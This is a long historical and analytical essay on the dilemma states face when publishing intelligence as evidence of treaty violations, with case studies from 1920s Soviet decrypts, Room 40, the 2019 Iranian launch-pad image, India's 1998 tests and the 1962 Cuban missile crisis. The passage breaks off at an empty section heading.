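# Protecting intelligence sources while using them as public evidence of treaty violations

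## Why does proving a violation put the source at risk?

States that accept limits on their weapons or conduct monitor one another for compliance. Much of this monitoring is secret and relies on satellites, intercepted messages and informants. It works until the other side learns how to hide from it. A government that discovers a violation this way often cannot show its evidence to anyone without also showing the violator what to conceal next time.

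During the wars in the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s, Germany released photographs taken by its drones. The release alerted Serbian leaders, who could then return to the killing sites, destroy the mass graves and scatter the evidence. *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, begins with this episode and calls the underlying problem a "disclosure dilemma", a term they had used in the title of a 2019 journal article, *The Disclosure Dilemma*. A state faces this dilemma when it would gain by telling others what it knows, but telling them would let somebody adapt in a way that hurts it. Both conditions are necessary. If the violator is an ally the state would rather not embarrass, it stays silent, and if everybody already knows how it collects its evidence, it can publish freely.

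### How states watch each other

Arms control treaties call a state's own monitoring systems its "national technical means" of verification. The phrase first appeared in the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), usually called the ABM Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against long-range missiles. Under Article XII, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or use deliberate concealment to defeat them.

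The United States and the Soviet Union never defined "national technical means". In practice the term covers photoreconnaissance satellites, radars and electronic surveillance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011). Allan Krass's *Technology and politics* (1985), a chapter of a verification study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives the American reason for leaving it undefined. A full list would have told the Soviets about systems they did not know of, and a partial list might have left the omitted systems without the treaty's protection. American negotiators usually explained Soviet reluctance by the listening stations the United States ran in third countries, which Moscow did not want to recognise as legitimate.

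Imagery means pictures taken from aircraft or satellites by camera or radar. An intercept is a message or signal collected without the sender's consent and decoded if necessary. Telemetry is the stream of data a missile radios to its own engineers during a test flight. Other antennas on land, at sea or in orbit can also pick it up, and analysts can use it to work out the missile's throw-weight, roughly the load it can carry. The SALT II agreement of 1979, which capped American and Soviet long-range weapons, limited throw-weight. The same data help analysts estimate the missile's accuracy, which SALT II did not limit but military planners very much want to know.

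In SIPRI's *The technology of verification*, an earlier chapter of the same study, Krass described the instruments of arms control verification as exactly the same as those of military intelligence. A satellite used to count missile silos for a treaty also supplies data for choosing targets. A government that reveals the satellite's abilities in order to win an argument about the treaty makes it less useful for both purposes.

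Intelligence agencies use the phrase "sources and methods" for the people, devices and techniques they use to collect information, as distinct from the information itself. The U.S. Intelligence Community Staff's *Glossary of Intelligence Terms and Definitions* (1989) defines them as things that, once compromised, would be open to counteraction that reduces their usefulness. Counteraction can be simple. A government that reads its own telephone calls in a foreign newspaper changes its telephones. One that sees its own building in a satellite photograph can move the work or cover it. If the information came from a person, that person may face expulsion, prison or death. The Soviet Union began encrypting its missile telemetry in the mid-1970s, Krass reported, after it learned through espionage how much American satellites could collect. Publishing evidence of a violation can also reveal what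 an agency is able to collect.

Governments guard against this by classification, a formal decision that information needs protection. President Barack Obama (2009), in *Classified National Security Information*, ordered American officials to classify secrets as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to whether disclosure could cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. Officials could classify intelligence sources and methods. The order exempted only two subjects from the general opening of records after fifty years, the identities of human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. In exceptional cases, an agency head or another senior official could decide, at their discretion, that the public interest in disclosure outweighed the harm, so the person deciding may run the agency that would lose the source.

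Instead of disclosing a report in full, an agency can sanitise it by editing out whatever would reveal how it obtained the information. American agencies do this routinely. Under *ICD 209 Tearline Production and Dissemination* (2012), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, they write "tearlines", passages that give the substance of a more secret report without identifying its sources or methods. A tearline suits readers who already trust the agency, but many of the people an accusing government has to convince do not.

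### Whom the evidence has to convince

The analysts who collected a photograph know which satellite took it, what else they have seen at the same site, and how often similar pictures have misled them. Their government can rely on that knowledge, and it can accept considerable doubt because it is asking a practical question. The Congressional Research Service describes the traditional American standard as confidence that the United States could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. Even so, deciding that another state has violated a treaty is a political judgement, because the data nearly always leave some uncertainty and the treaty's wording may leave more.

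Close allies can sometimes see the raw intelligence, but they are seldom the only governments whose support matters. In a draft of their book's theory chapter, Carnegie and Carson give the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes and whose Board of Governors votes on suspected cheating. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but still need the votes of Ghana and Estonia.

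Legislators can often read secret reports, but they vote on treaties and budgets in public and must justify those votes to people who haven't seen the reports. In January 1984 President Ronald Reagan sent Congress a list of alleged Soviet violations. A senior official, asked about such allegations, insisted that the evidence was hard and the cheating beyond dispute. The Federation of American Scientists, working outside the government, concluded that few of the charges, if any, could be proved. Krass, who recounts the exchange, attributed the disagreement partly to vague treaty language and partly to bias in how officials filter evidence before passing it up, so the outsiders' doubts did not come only from seeing less evidence.

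An international inspectorate needs a place to check and preferably a date. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) describes a natural division of labour in which national agencies are better at finding the first signs of a hidden programme, while international bodies have the legitimacy to send people to the site. Peacekeepers who are told only that somebody has broken a ceasefire likewise don't know where to look. Courts need even more detail. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had to show who had given particular orders, and that could require intercepted communications, which are among the easiest sources to lose.

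The general public is the only audience that always includes the violator. It needs the least technical detail and probably the most visible proof, such as the aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites that the United States displayed in 1962.

### What counts as a violation

How much a government must prove, and to whom, also depends on what sort of promise the other state has broken. A treaty gives the accuser a text to cite and sometimes a place to complain, such as the Standing Consultative Commission set up by the ABM Treaty, where the two parties could raise questions about compliance. An assurance made outside a treaty provides neither. The Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 broke a pledge not to place offensive weapons in the Americas, but they violated no arms control treaty. Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, misled Washington about its nuclear weapons programme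 in the 1970s. In such cases the accuser has to prove both the promise and the breach to whichever governments and publics choose to pay attention.

United Nations Security Council resolutions differ from treaties because the Council can impose obligations on a state that never agreed to them. *Coming to Terms with Security*, a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), therefore treats verification under a Council mandate separately from verification of treaties between two states. Its examples of Council-mandated verification are the two commissions that searched Iraq for banned weapons. When the alleged violation is of a Council resolution, the accuser's main audience is the Council, where any permanent member can block a response.

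The United States never ratified SALT II, so its provisions had no force in international law, yet Reagan's 1984 list charged the Soviets with violating an understanding on telemetry attached to it. Even a perfect photograph of a weapon may not settle whether anyone broke a rule. Washington could clearly see the SS-19 missile when the Soviet Union deployed it, but the two countries disputed whether it counted as a "heavy missile" under an earlier agreement, SALT I. The definition that made it one was an American interpretation that Moscow had not accepted.

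Publishing evidence of a violation can fail even when the evidence is sound and the source survives, because the violation may have been unintended. In 1975 investigators discovered that CIA researchers had kept samples of biological toxins that President Nixon had ordered destroyed to comply with the Biological Weapons Convention. Krass classes this as an unintended violation and argues that a public accusation in such a case is a serious mistake, because the accused government will defend the culprits when it might otherwise have corrected them quietly.

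### A small calculation

The choice can be set out as a comparison. Publishing is worth it when

(rise in the chance of correction) × (value of correction) > (chance of losing the source) × (value of the source).

Correction here means that the violator stops the violation or undoes it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a correction is worth 100 and the source is worth 40. Publishing the evidence raises the chance of correction by 0.3 and carries a 0.6 chance of losing the source. The expected gain is 30 and the expected loss is 24, for a net gain of 6. A private briefing to selected governments raises the chance of correction by only 0.2, but it lowers the risk to the source to 0.1. The expected gain is then 20 and the expected loss is 4, for a net gain of 16.

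Publishing therefore passes the test but is still a worse choice than the briefing. With these probabilities, it is the better choice only when a correction is worth more than five times as much as the source. That could be true if the violation involves a nuclear weapon and the source is a satellite whose abilities the other side has largely guessed. It is much less likely if the breach is minor and the source is a well-placed agent.

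Sanitising evidence does not by itself change whether it is worth publishing. If editing halves both the risk to the source and the evidence's power to persuade, it also halves the net gain from publishing. Editing helps only when it reduces the risk proportionally more than the persuasiveness, and the details that convince outsiders are often the ones that expose how the evidence was collected. Carnegie and Carson add that an accuser usually has a stake in the outcome, so an audience given only its conclusions has good reason to discount them.

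The probability used to calculate the expected loss should include only the risk that publication adds. If a leak or a new technology had a 0.5 chance of exposing the method anyway, for example, publishing adds only 0.1, so the expected loss is 4 and the net rises to 26. Publication also adds little risk when the target already knows that a satellite is watching and cannot afford to move its work underground. The same is often true of releasing old intelligence.

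Even with the right probabilities, the comparison treats each violation as a single event, so it leaves out deterrence, among other things. Exposure is supposed to deter other would-be violators, and Krass reports the argument that the threat of exposure is credible only if governments carry it out in serious cases. If publishing also cut the chance of another equally grave violation by 0.15, its total would rise by 15, to 21, compared with 16 for the private briefing.

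Whether exposure has that effect is uncertain. American critics of arms control in the 1980s argued that Moscow had learned from SALT I that getting caught had few consequences. In early 2022 the United States released a great deal of intelligence about Russia's plans for Ukraine, and Russia invaded anyway. FedScoop's *Intelligence community navigating role of alerting public through information disclosures* reports that failure, but also that William Burns, then director of the CIA, considered the releases very effective in the wider information campaign. These releases warned of a future attack rather than proving a past violation, so they are weak evidence either way.

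Publicizing a violation can also lead to more violations. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), argue that a state will expect less disgrace for cheating if it learns that many others cheat, and may want a bomb if it learns that a rival is building one. In American records on nuclear proliferation, they found that officials tended to conceal a violation when they thought it irreversible and likely to set off others. In terms of the calculation, the chance of correction was close to zero, and publishing had a further disadvantage that the formula leaves out.

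The accuser's reputation also carries over from one case to the next. A government whose evidence holds up will find it easier to convince people the next time, perhaps with less detail, but if it gets a charge wrong, nobody may believe it later when it is right. Krass thought the United States had probably damaged its credibility in this way by accusing the Soviets and their allies of using "yellow rain", a supposed toxin weapon, in South-East Asia and Afghanistan.

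Finally, the same two states will deal with each other again. A source is valuable today because of the violations it might reveal later, so losing it makes the next violation harder to detect as well as harder to prove. But if a government always protects its sources, its opponent sees repeated violations pass without comment and may conclude that nobody is watching or that nobody minds.

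## What does a published photograph or intercept tell the other side?

When a government publishes a photograph or intercept as evidence of what another state has done, that state's specialists will study it to find out how the government got it. If it is a satellite photograph, they can work out much of the answer with one formula and some basic geometry.

### Working back from the picture to the camera

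No mirror can focus light to a perfect point. Light spreads slightly when it meets the edge of any opening, an effect called diffraction, and two objects that lie too close together merge into one blur. A wider mirror spreads the light less. For a telescope looking down at the ground the limit is roughly

ground resolution ≈ 1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ mirror diameter.

Ground resolution is the size of the smallest detail an image can show on the ground. The best a satellite can achieve is 1.22 times the wavelength of the light times the distance to the target, divided by the diameter of the mirror. The factor 1.22 comes from the mirror's circular shape. With green light (a wavelength of 500 nanometres, or 0.0000005 metres), a satellite 300 kilometres from its target with a mirror 2.4 metres across can at best separate objects 7.6 centimetres apart.

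A foreign analyst can use the detail in a published picture to estimate the minimum size of the camera's mirror. If a picture taken from 300 kilometres shows detail 10 centimetres across, the mirror must measure at least 0.183 ÷ 0.10, or about 1.8 metres. The real mirror may be larger because cameras fall short of the diffraction limit. Air blurs the view, the detector may be coarser than the optics, and the government may have degraded the picture before releasing it. Distance matters as much as mirror size. From 20 kilometres, about the height at which American U-2 aircraft photographed Cuba in 1962, a lens 12 centimetres wide could in theory record the same detail.

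A satellite's mirror stays the same size for its whole life, so analysts who know that size can calculate what the satellite could see on any other pass. A 1.8-metre mirror that resolves 10 centimetres from 300 kilometres resolves about 20 centimetres from 600. This gives engineers at a secret site a rough guide to what they must cover and what they can leave in the open, although a long, thin object such as a cable can show up against bright sand even when it is narrower than the resolution.

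To use the formula this way, the analyst needs the distance, which means knowing where the satellite was. The picture often supplies that too.

On 30 August 2019 President Donald Trump posted on Twitter a photograph of an Iranian launch pad where a rocket had just exploded. The picture was so sharp that Jeffrey Lewis, who studies satellite imagery professionally, at first thought a drone had taken it (Brumfiel 2022, *Trump tweeted an image from a spy satellite, declassified document shows*, NPR). Although the post did not name the satellite and a black block hid one corner of the picture, analysts and hobbyists identified a likely source within hours.

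Christiaan Triebert, a visual investigations journalist, concluded from the shadows in a surveillance photo of an Iranian launch pad that the camera had been overhead between 1:30 and 2:30 p.m. local time. Amateurs track classified satellites across the night sky and publish the satellites' orbits. Michael Thompson, a graduate student, calculated from such data that a secret American satellite called USA 224 had passed over the site shortly after 2:10, according to Spaceflight Now's *Surveillance photos reveal apparent explosion on Iranian launch pad*. Experts believe USA 224 is one of the KH-11 satellites, the main American series for photographic reconnaissance.

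Marco Langbroek, a satellite tracker in the Dutch city of Leiden, then narrowed the time to seconds in *Image from Trump tweet identified as imagery by USA 224* (2019). The launch pad is circular, so it looks like an oval when seen at a slant. The oval's short axis divided by its long axis equals the sine of the camera's angle above the horizon. Langbroek measured the oval and got an angle of 46 degrees. According to the orbit the amateurs had calculated, the satellite was almost directly above the pad at 09:43:47 Universal Time and reached 46 degrees about half a minute later, when it was south of the pad, 283 kilometres up and 385 kilometres away. A simulated view from that point closely matched the picture.

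He checked the result with a shadow. A mast beside the pad cast a shadow that ran almost through the middle of an access road, whose bearing he could measure on Google Earth. The bearing gave the direction of the sun, which astronomical tables put there at 09:46, two minutes later than the satellite's orbit implied. A one-degree error in measuring the shadow would explain the difference. He called the match "perfect, basically" (KPBS, 2019).

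A reader objected that the post showed a photograph of a paper print, so the phone's tilt might have squashed the circle. Langbroek accepted the point but thought the error was small, since a tilted phone would have left part of the print out of focus. The close match with the simulation also suggests that the error was not large.

With his distance and a 2.4-metre mirror, the size he gives for the KH-11, the formula gives a resolution of 9.8 centimetres. On flat ground seen at that slant, the resolution is about 14 centimetres along the line of sight. Images from the best-known commercial satellites were several times coarser. MPR News' *President Trump tweets sensitive surveillance image of Iran* (2019) cited 46 centimetres for one of the sharpest.

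Trump's post gave Iran and Russia a recent, authentic sample of the satellite's work. Amateurs had already followed its orbit for years, outsiders had an estimate of its mirror, and KH-11 pictures had leaked before. But specialists first guessed that the image came from a drone or aircraft, which suggests that it was better than many outsiders expected. Robert Cardillo ran the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced the image, until early 2019. He told Brumfiel he assumed that Russia and Iran had studied it, because the United States would have set up a task force to examine an equivalent Russian picture. Cardillo also thought commercial imagery had made such pictures less sensitive. Other former officials disagreed about the harm, according to Lobo Institute's *More than two years after Trump tweeted a classified image of Iran*, a reposted news report.

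The benefit is easier to judge, because Trump was not proving a treaty violation and NPR had already reported the explosion from commercial pictures the day before. He said he had an absolute right to release the image, and the secrecy specialist Steven Aftergood thought he was probably within the law. The agency formally declassified the image three years later, after NPR filed a Freedom of Information Act request, but withheld many details of the briefing slide it came from.

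### Why a decoded message gives away more

A state can respond more effectively to a published telegram than to a published satellite photograph. It can cover what the satellite photographed, but it cannot stop the satellite from coming back. Because it holds the original telegram, it can look up the date, find the cipher used that day and replace it. The accuser may then lose everything sent over that channel, including messages unrelated to the violation. Paraphrasing the telegram helps only if several messages or people could have been the source of the same fact.

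British governments disclosed decoded Soviet messages three times in seven years. The Government Code and Cypher School, Britain's codebreaking office, opened in 1919 with 53 staff, according to McKay's *British SIGINT and the Bear, 1919-1941* (1997). Ernst Fetterlein, the tsar's former chief codebreaker, led its work on Soviet diplomatic ciphers. In August 1920 the prime minister, David Lloyd George, let the press print some of the decoded messages, hoping to embarrass Moscow into better behaviour. Soviet radio traffic had disappeared by December, and it returned in March 1921 with a more secure cipher.

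Bokša, in *The evolution of the British secret service*, attributes the silence to the publication. Andrew (1977), in *The British Secret Service and Anglo-Soviet Relations in the 1920s Part I*, disagrees. He argues that Moscow decided to change its codes only after Mikhail Frunze, a Red Army commander, sent Lenin a warning in December 1920. British intelligence chiefs did not know about the warning and blamed their own politicians. But John Tiltman, a young army officer on Fetterlein's team, remembered a first change of system in about November, before the warning. In *Experiences 1920-1939*, he also describes how he broke the next version the following spring, using a message in which a Soviet clerk had enciphered the Russian word for "treaty" the same way seven times.

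In March 1921 Britain and Soviet Russia signed the Anglo-Soviet Trade Agreement, in which each promised to refrain from hostile action and from official propaganda against the other's institutions. Britain complained of violations within six months. Moscow replied that the charges were unfounded or rested on forgeries. Britain answered that it had checked its sources carefully but could not disclose many of them, which gave people outside the government no reason to change their minds.

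Lord Curzon, the foreign secretary, went further in May 1923 with a note of protest that drew on decoded telegrams. Moscow responded with a wider pledge not to fund or otherwise support anyone who spread discontent in any part of the British Empire. That year it also brought in a new kind of cipher, in which clerks added a long string of figures to each coded message. British codebreakers had to reconstruct the string before they could read anything. In January 1924 a Foreign Office official wrote that Britain was perhaps no longer able to interpret the wireless messages on which it had based its charges the previous May.

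The gap was temporary. Tiltman, by then working for the army in India, recovered much of the first of these systems in late 1924, some time after Fetterlein had solved a similar one in London. Tiltman blamed the delay partly on his own lack of experience and did not connect the new cipher with Curzon's note. If the note did cause the change, Britain lost roughly a year of reading Soviet messages and gained a written promise that, according to later British ministers, Moscow never kept.

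On 12 May 1927 police raided the London building shared by the Soviet Trade Delegation and Arcos, a Soviet trading company, to look for a missing military document. They found papers about Communist agitation but not the document, and the government had to justify the raid. On 24 May the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, read several telegrams to the House of Commons. Hansard (1927), the official record of Parliament, records that he gave the date, sender and recipient of each. One, dated 12 November 1926, had gone from the Soviet foreign ministry to its representative in Peking. Two others, dated 1 and 13 April 1927, had gone from the Soviet chargé d'affaires in London to Moscow. While reading the telegram of 1 April, Baldwin said there was "one word missing". Codebreakers leave such gaps when a group of figures arrives garbled or stands for a word they haven't yet worked out, and a stolen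 copy would be less likely to have one.

In Parliament, Lloyd George asked for the documents in full with their headings, which he said were important because they indicated where the papers came from. Baldwin agreed to publish in full the document he had quoted only in part. Two days later the foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told the House that he had a great mass of other information and thought it undesirable to produce more than he needed (Hansard, 1927). When a member later asked how messages between Moscow and Peking had reached him, Chamberlain refused to answer, citing the public interest (Hansard, *Documents Command Paper 2874*).

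By then his silence protected very little. The government had printed the telegrams in an official paper, and one was dated 18 May, according to the notes to *British Intelligence and the Breach with Russia in 1927* (1982). Moscow could therefore see that Britain was reading its current cipher within days. The telegrams did not show how Britain had collected the raw messages. McKay found that Britain's secret service had obtained copies of many of them from the Peking post office. Knowing about the post office would hardly have mattered to Moscow once it knew that Britain could read the cipher.

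Publishing the telegrams did not lead to a confession either. Arkady Rosengolz, the chargé d'affaires, denied that he or his staff had sent or received any such telegrams, according to a press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's digitised newspaper archive. Britain ended the Trade Agreement and broke off relations. Baldwin used the telegrams to defend that decision at home, and said his government had not approached Moscow again between the raid and the decision.

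The Soviet foreign ministry turned to the one-time pad, a cipher that adds random figures to each message from a sheet used only once. Nobody can break it if clerks follow the rules. Alastair Denniston, who ran the codebreaking office, complained that the government had found it "necessary to compromise our work beyond question". Bokša reports Andrew's conclusion that Britain read almost no high-grade Soviet diplomatic traffic for the next twenty years.

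Moscow's change of ciphers seems to have been less abrupt than some accounts suggest. Tiltman's group in India, which followed Soviet messages to Kabul and Tashkent, kept recovering codes until the summer of 1928, and he dated the first one-time pads to that year. Clerks could use each of those early pads twice, which let his group read a few formulaic messages. From 1930 Tiltman also broke the radio traffic of the Comintern, the Moscow-run association of Communist parties, so Britain could still follow some of the activity that Baldwin had complained about. Still, the link between publication and the loss of access is stronger here than in 1920 or 1923, because Moscow had seen proof that its current cipher was compromised and within about a year replaced it with one that Britain could not break.

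### The Room 40 decrypts

While Baldwin was reading out Soviet telegrams, German officials were studying a collection of German telegrams decoded by Room 40, the British Admiralty's codebreaking section in the First World War. They concerned German sabotage in the United States before America entered the war. Private companies claiming damages were trying to prove this abuse of American neutrality.

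The fullest account of the damage is *The Room 40 Compromise*, a secret study by the National Security Agency, the American codebreaking agency, which declassified it in 2012. It describes how Amos Peaslee, a New York lawyer for the companies, called on Admiral Reginald Hall in London on 27 August 1925. Hall had directed naval intelligence during the war and had kept a private archive of more than 10,000 decoded messages. Hall went shooting in Scotland for a weekend and let Peaslee go through them while he was away. Peaslee chose 264 and took copies home. Accounts differ on whether Hall had permission, and *The Room 40 Compromise* suggests that any authorisation came afterwards.

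Peaslee filed the messages on 14 and 25 March 1927 with the Mixed Claims Commission, which handled American war claims against Germany. The German government received them as the opposing party. Its officials could see from the dates and addresses which links the British had read, and from the wording that the British had rebuilt the codebooks.

Germany learned more when its representatives hinted that they would contest the messages as forgeries. Peaslee, alarmed, asked Hall for help, and Hall offered to produce the codebooks and the experts and to repeat the decoding in front of him. Germany promptly dropped the challenge. Hall had offered to demonstrate the codebreaking that he had gone to great trouble to hide in 1917, when he made it look as if American agents had obtained the text of the Zimmermann telegram, the decoded German offer of an alliance to Mexico. The NSA's author suspects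 that the forgery charge was a ploy to draw out such proof. Either way, any accuser who has to authenticate an intercept faces the same pressure to reveal its methods.

According to German records captured in 1945, officials of the German army's cipher agency met the firm that made the Enigma cipher machine on 28 March 1927, two weeks after Peaslee's first filing. They discussed adding plugs that would let operators change the wiring, and a contract with strict secrecy terms followed on 2 May. These became the plugboard that made the wartime Enigma much harder to break. In May the Foreign Ministry received three proposals for new equipment to print one-time pads, and in October it paid 17,800 Reichsmarks for the set it chose. It spent more than 200,000 Reichsmarks on cipher security from 1927 to 1933.

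The NSA study calls these developments direct results of the compromise. But it also concedes that the captured German papers never refer directly to the Room 40 messages and that the effects "must be inferred". The records document the meeting, the contract and the purchases, but not why German officials acted.

Some of the study's own evidence weakens the inference. The Enigma firm had applied for a patent on variable plugging in August 1926, seven months before Peaslee's first filing. The Foreign Ministry had used one-time pads since the end of the war, largely because of the Zimmermann affair, and had bought its first machine for printing them in 1925. Germany was also rearming in secret, which gave both departments more to hide. Winston Churchill had told the public in 1923 how Britain obtained a German naval codebook, yet the German navy showed no sign of alarm in 1927 and did not get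 the improved Enigma until 1934.

Timing is the best evidence for a connection. The army held an urgent meeting two weeks after the first filing. About two months after the filing, the Foreign Ministry was collecting proposals for new equipment, which it bought in October. This sequence is hard to dismiss, and the messages probably sped up improvements that both departments already had reason to make. That is a weaker claim than the study's suggestion that Hall and Peaslee bore responsibility for wartime losses at sea. The messages achieved little as evidence. Germany won the case in 1930, and the commission reversed the result in 1939 on other grounds.

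### India, 1995 to 1998

People who warn against showing satellite pictures to a suspect often cite India. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so testing nuclear weapons broke no treaty, but the United States was trying to stop it. In December 1995 American newspapers reported that satellites had seen suspicious activity at Pokhran, the desert site of India's 1974 nuclear test. The American ambassador, Frank Wisner, reportedly showed Indian officials satellite images in private. India did not test at that time, but on 11 and 13 May 1998 it announced five nuclear explosions at Pokhran, and American intelligence had given no warning.

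According to later accounts of the preparations, the engineers seemed to know what a satellite would notice. They reportedly worked mostly at night, returned heavy machines to their usual places before dawn, hid cables, and heaped the excavated sand to look like dunes. Pictures shown in 1995 could have taught them which signs had given them away, which they could not have learned just from hearing that satellites were watching.

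But India knew from the newspaper reports alone that somebody had spotted the work, and anybody could calculate roughly when a satellite would pass. Much of the digging had also been done years earlier, so there was less to see in 1998 than at a new site.

The Americans also looked less carefully than they could have. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure for the director of the CIA, criticised the assumption that India's new government would reason as Washington did. The governing party had campaigned on a promise to consider nuclear weapons, but analysts did not take that promise seriously. Jeremiah also found that there were too few imagery analysts and too few informants. Indian officials had meanwhile reassured American visitors. According to press reports, a satellite photographed signs of preparation hours before the first explosion, but nobody studied the pictures until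 afterwards.

If those reports are correct, India did not hide all its preparations, and analysts missed them partly through inattention. The 1995 briefing probably helped India hide its preparations better, but it cannot explain why analysts did not expect a test in 1998. The briefing may also have benefited Washington by helping to delay the test by more than two years, although India had its own reasons to hesitate, including the threat of sanctions.

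### Why nobody can put a figure on the loss

A state that learns something from a disclosure has good reason to hide it. The German army placed its Enigma changes under a wartime secrecy law, and the NSA study found no sign of them in German traffic at the time. The effects appeared years later, when Britain and the United States encountered ciphers they could not read. By then nobody could tell how much the lawsuit had contributed and how much was ordinary improvement in cipher machines.

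That ordinary improvement affects how the value of a correction compares with the value of a source. Suppose a state has a one-in-four chance each year of replacing a cipher for reasons unconnected with any disclosure. The codebreakers can then expect to read it for another four years on average. If publication makes the state change the cipher tomorrow, they lose about four years of messages, even if they can't read the new cipher for twenty. The estimate is too low if the state would otherwise have moved to another breakable cipher, as the Soviet Union did in 1923. If it took the shock of 1927 to push Moscow into a much better cipher, the loss would include every later cipher that Britain might have solved.

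Some of the damage also falls inside the agency that lost the source. Bokša argues that the disclosures made Denniston so anxious to keep his office out of sight that in 1923, when the armed services wanted it to approach university mathematicians, it refused. Denniston reversed that policy in the late 1930s and recruited Alan Turing, among others. He might have hired mathematicians earlier without the disclosures, a loss that a count of unread telegrams would not include.

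The people best placed to estimate a loss are seldom neutral. Codebreakers have reason to blame ministers, as British intelligence chiefs did in 1920 without knowing about Frunze's warning. The NSA study ends by urging readers to learn that "decrypts do have consequences", and its author had an interest in making those consequences look large. A minister who has authorised a disclosure has the opposite interest, and can usually point out that the other side already suspected something. Settling the argument would require the other side's records, including its reasons for changing a cipher or covering a cable. In the German case, investigators obtained many of those records after Germany's defeat but did not find the reasons.

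## How did the United States show its evidence in October 1962?

The Soviet Union violated no arms control treaty by putting missiles in Cuba, but it broke public and private assurances. In January 1961 Premier Nikita Khrushchev told a gathering at the Cuban embassy in Moscow that talk of Soviet rocket bases in Cuba was a "foul slander", according to the chronology by Chang and Kornbluh (1998). On 4 September 1962 the White House warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if it found weapons there that could threaten the United States, as the University of Virginia Press' *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4* recounts. A week later the Soviet news agency TASS announced that the equipment going to Cuba was purely defensive. On 18 October, two days after President John F. Kennedy had seen photographs of the missiles, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei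 Gromyko, repeated the denial to him in person.

No treaty defined which weapons were forbidden, so the dispute was over whether the Soviet weapons in Cuba were "offensive". American aircraft had photographed anti-aircraft missiles there in August, but those fitted the Soviet account that the weapons were defensive. To show that Moscow had lied, Washington had to prove that there were other missiles on the island and that they could reach American cities. At a White House meeting transcribed in the JFK Library's *President Kennedy's appointments, October 16, 1962*, Secretary of State Dean Rusk proposed asking the Organization of American States to declare a violation of the Rio Pact, the mutual defence treaty of the American republics. The Soviet Union was not a party to the pact, so that finding could justify action in the region without showing that Moscow had broken a treaty it had signed.

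### From the film to the president

Sherman Kent, who chaired the CIA's Board of National Estimates, helped carry the evidence to Europe. He described the experience in *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962* (1972), an originally secret article in the agency's internal journal. At 7:37 on the morning of 14 October, Major Richard Heyser crossed the Cuban coast in a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane. In six minutes over the island, he took 928 pictures of a strip 75 miles wide. The best had a ground resolution of about three feet (90 centimetres).

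A courier aircraft took the film to Maryland, where a naval centre developed it overnight. Copies reached the National Photographic Interpretation Center, the government's main office for analysing reconnaissance photographs, just before ten the next morning. By four that afternoon the interpreters were almost certain they had found large surface-to-surface missiles. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, heard at about nine in the evening. He let the president sleep and gave the interpreters another night to work.

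In a photograph with a resolution of 90 centimetres, a missile 20 metres long and less than 2 metres thick is about twenty of the smallest visible details long and barely two wide. Interpreters could therefore measure the missile much better than they could make out its features. The CIA's first report on the sites, dated 16 October, relied heavily on size. The long canvas-covered trailers matched those that carried two types of Soviet missile, with ranges of 700 and 1,100 nautical miles, and looked too large for a shorter-range type. The analysts could not identify any place for storing nuclear warheads.

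Arthur Lundahl, who directed the interpretation centre, showed the pictures to Kennedy that morning. According to the historian Sheldon Stern, writing for the History News Network, Lundahl identified the missiles by their length and admitted that his staff had seen no comparable site in the Soviet Union, where American overflights had stopped in 1960. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, saw only what might have been a field cleared for a farm or the basement of a house.

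For the next six days, almost nobody outside a small group of officials knew about the missiles. Rusk thought the government had to announce the discovery that week, and the president asked for advice on whether to reveal either the missiles or the surveillance flights. The government waited mainly for military and diplomatic reasons, rather than to protect the U-2. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted any air strike to hit the missiles above ground, and because they were mobile, the Soviets could hide them quickly once they knew of the discovery. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, feared that a public warning would push the Soviets into promising to retaliate. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead of an air strike, calling it a "quarantine" to make it sound less provocative, and wanted his allies to hear about it before the Soviets did. Robert Kennedy's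 memoir *Thirteen Days* (1969) records that the president did not mention the photographs when he met Gromyko on 18 October.

### Briefing the allies

Kennedy was to speak on television at 7 p.m. Washington time on 22 October. American envoys were to see the British prime minister about twelve hours earlier, then the French and German leaders, and the Canadians last. Each envoy carried a letter from Kennedy, the text of the speech and copies of the photographs, and had a CIA officer with him to explain the photographs. A few senior CIA officers wondered whether anyone would believe the photographs, which were the only solid evidence, so they told the briefers to record how each audience reacted.

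The United States first showed the photographs to British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan, who looked at them for no more than a few seconds and said that if the president was convinced, that was "good enough for him". He wondered aloud whether it would have been better to confront Khrushchev privately with the evidence and an ultimatum. Chester Cooper, the CIA officer who briefed him, soon wrote an account that the State Department later published as *Memorandum for the record*. Macmillan's private secretary followed Cooper out of the room and told him that the government would struggle to give strong support unless Parliament and the public were convinced.

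In Paris, President Charles de Gaulle told Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state standing in for the ambassador, that he needed no evidence. He said Kennedy would not have sent a man of Acheson's standing to misinform him. Acheson suggested that he might find it interesting, and Kent brought in the pictures. When Kent pointed out the map symbol for an anti-aircraft site, de Gaulle recognised it and found others himself. He also used a reading glass to examine Soviet fighters on an airfield. In Bonn, the CIA's R. Jack Smith briefed Chancellor Konrad Adenauer, who showed no surprise at what the Soviets had done.

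The Canadian prime minister, John Diefenbaker, was less comfortable with it. While reading Kennedy's speech, he wrote himself a note about how to present proof to the United Nations or the Organization of American States. The photographs seemed to reassure him, but that evening he suggested to the House of Commons that unaligned countries inspect the sites. The next day he had to explain that he had not meant to question Kennedy's facts.

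The ambassadors on the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, saw one unclassified map of the missiles' ranges. Kent showed them no photographs, and they did not ask about sources. The closest thing to an independent check came in London on 23 October, when a team of British Air Ministry officers examined the photographs.

### Trimming the prints

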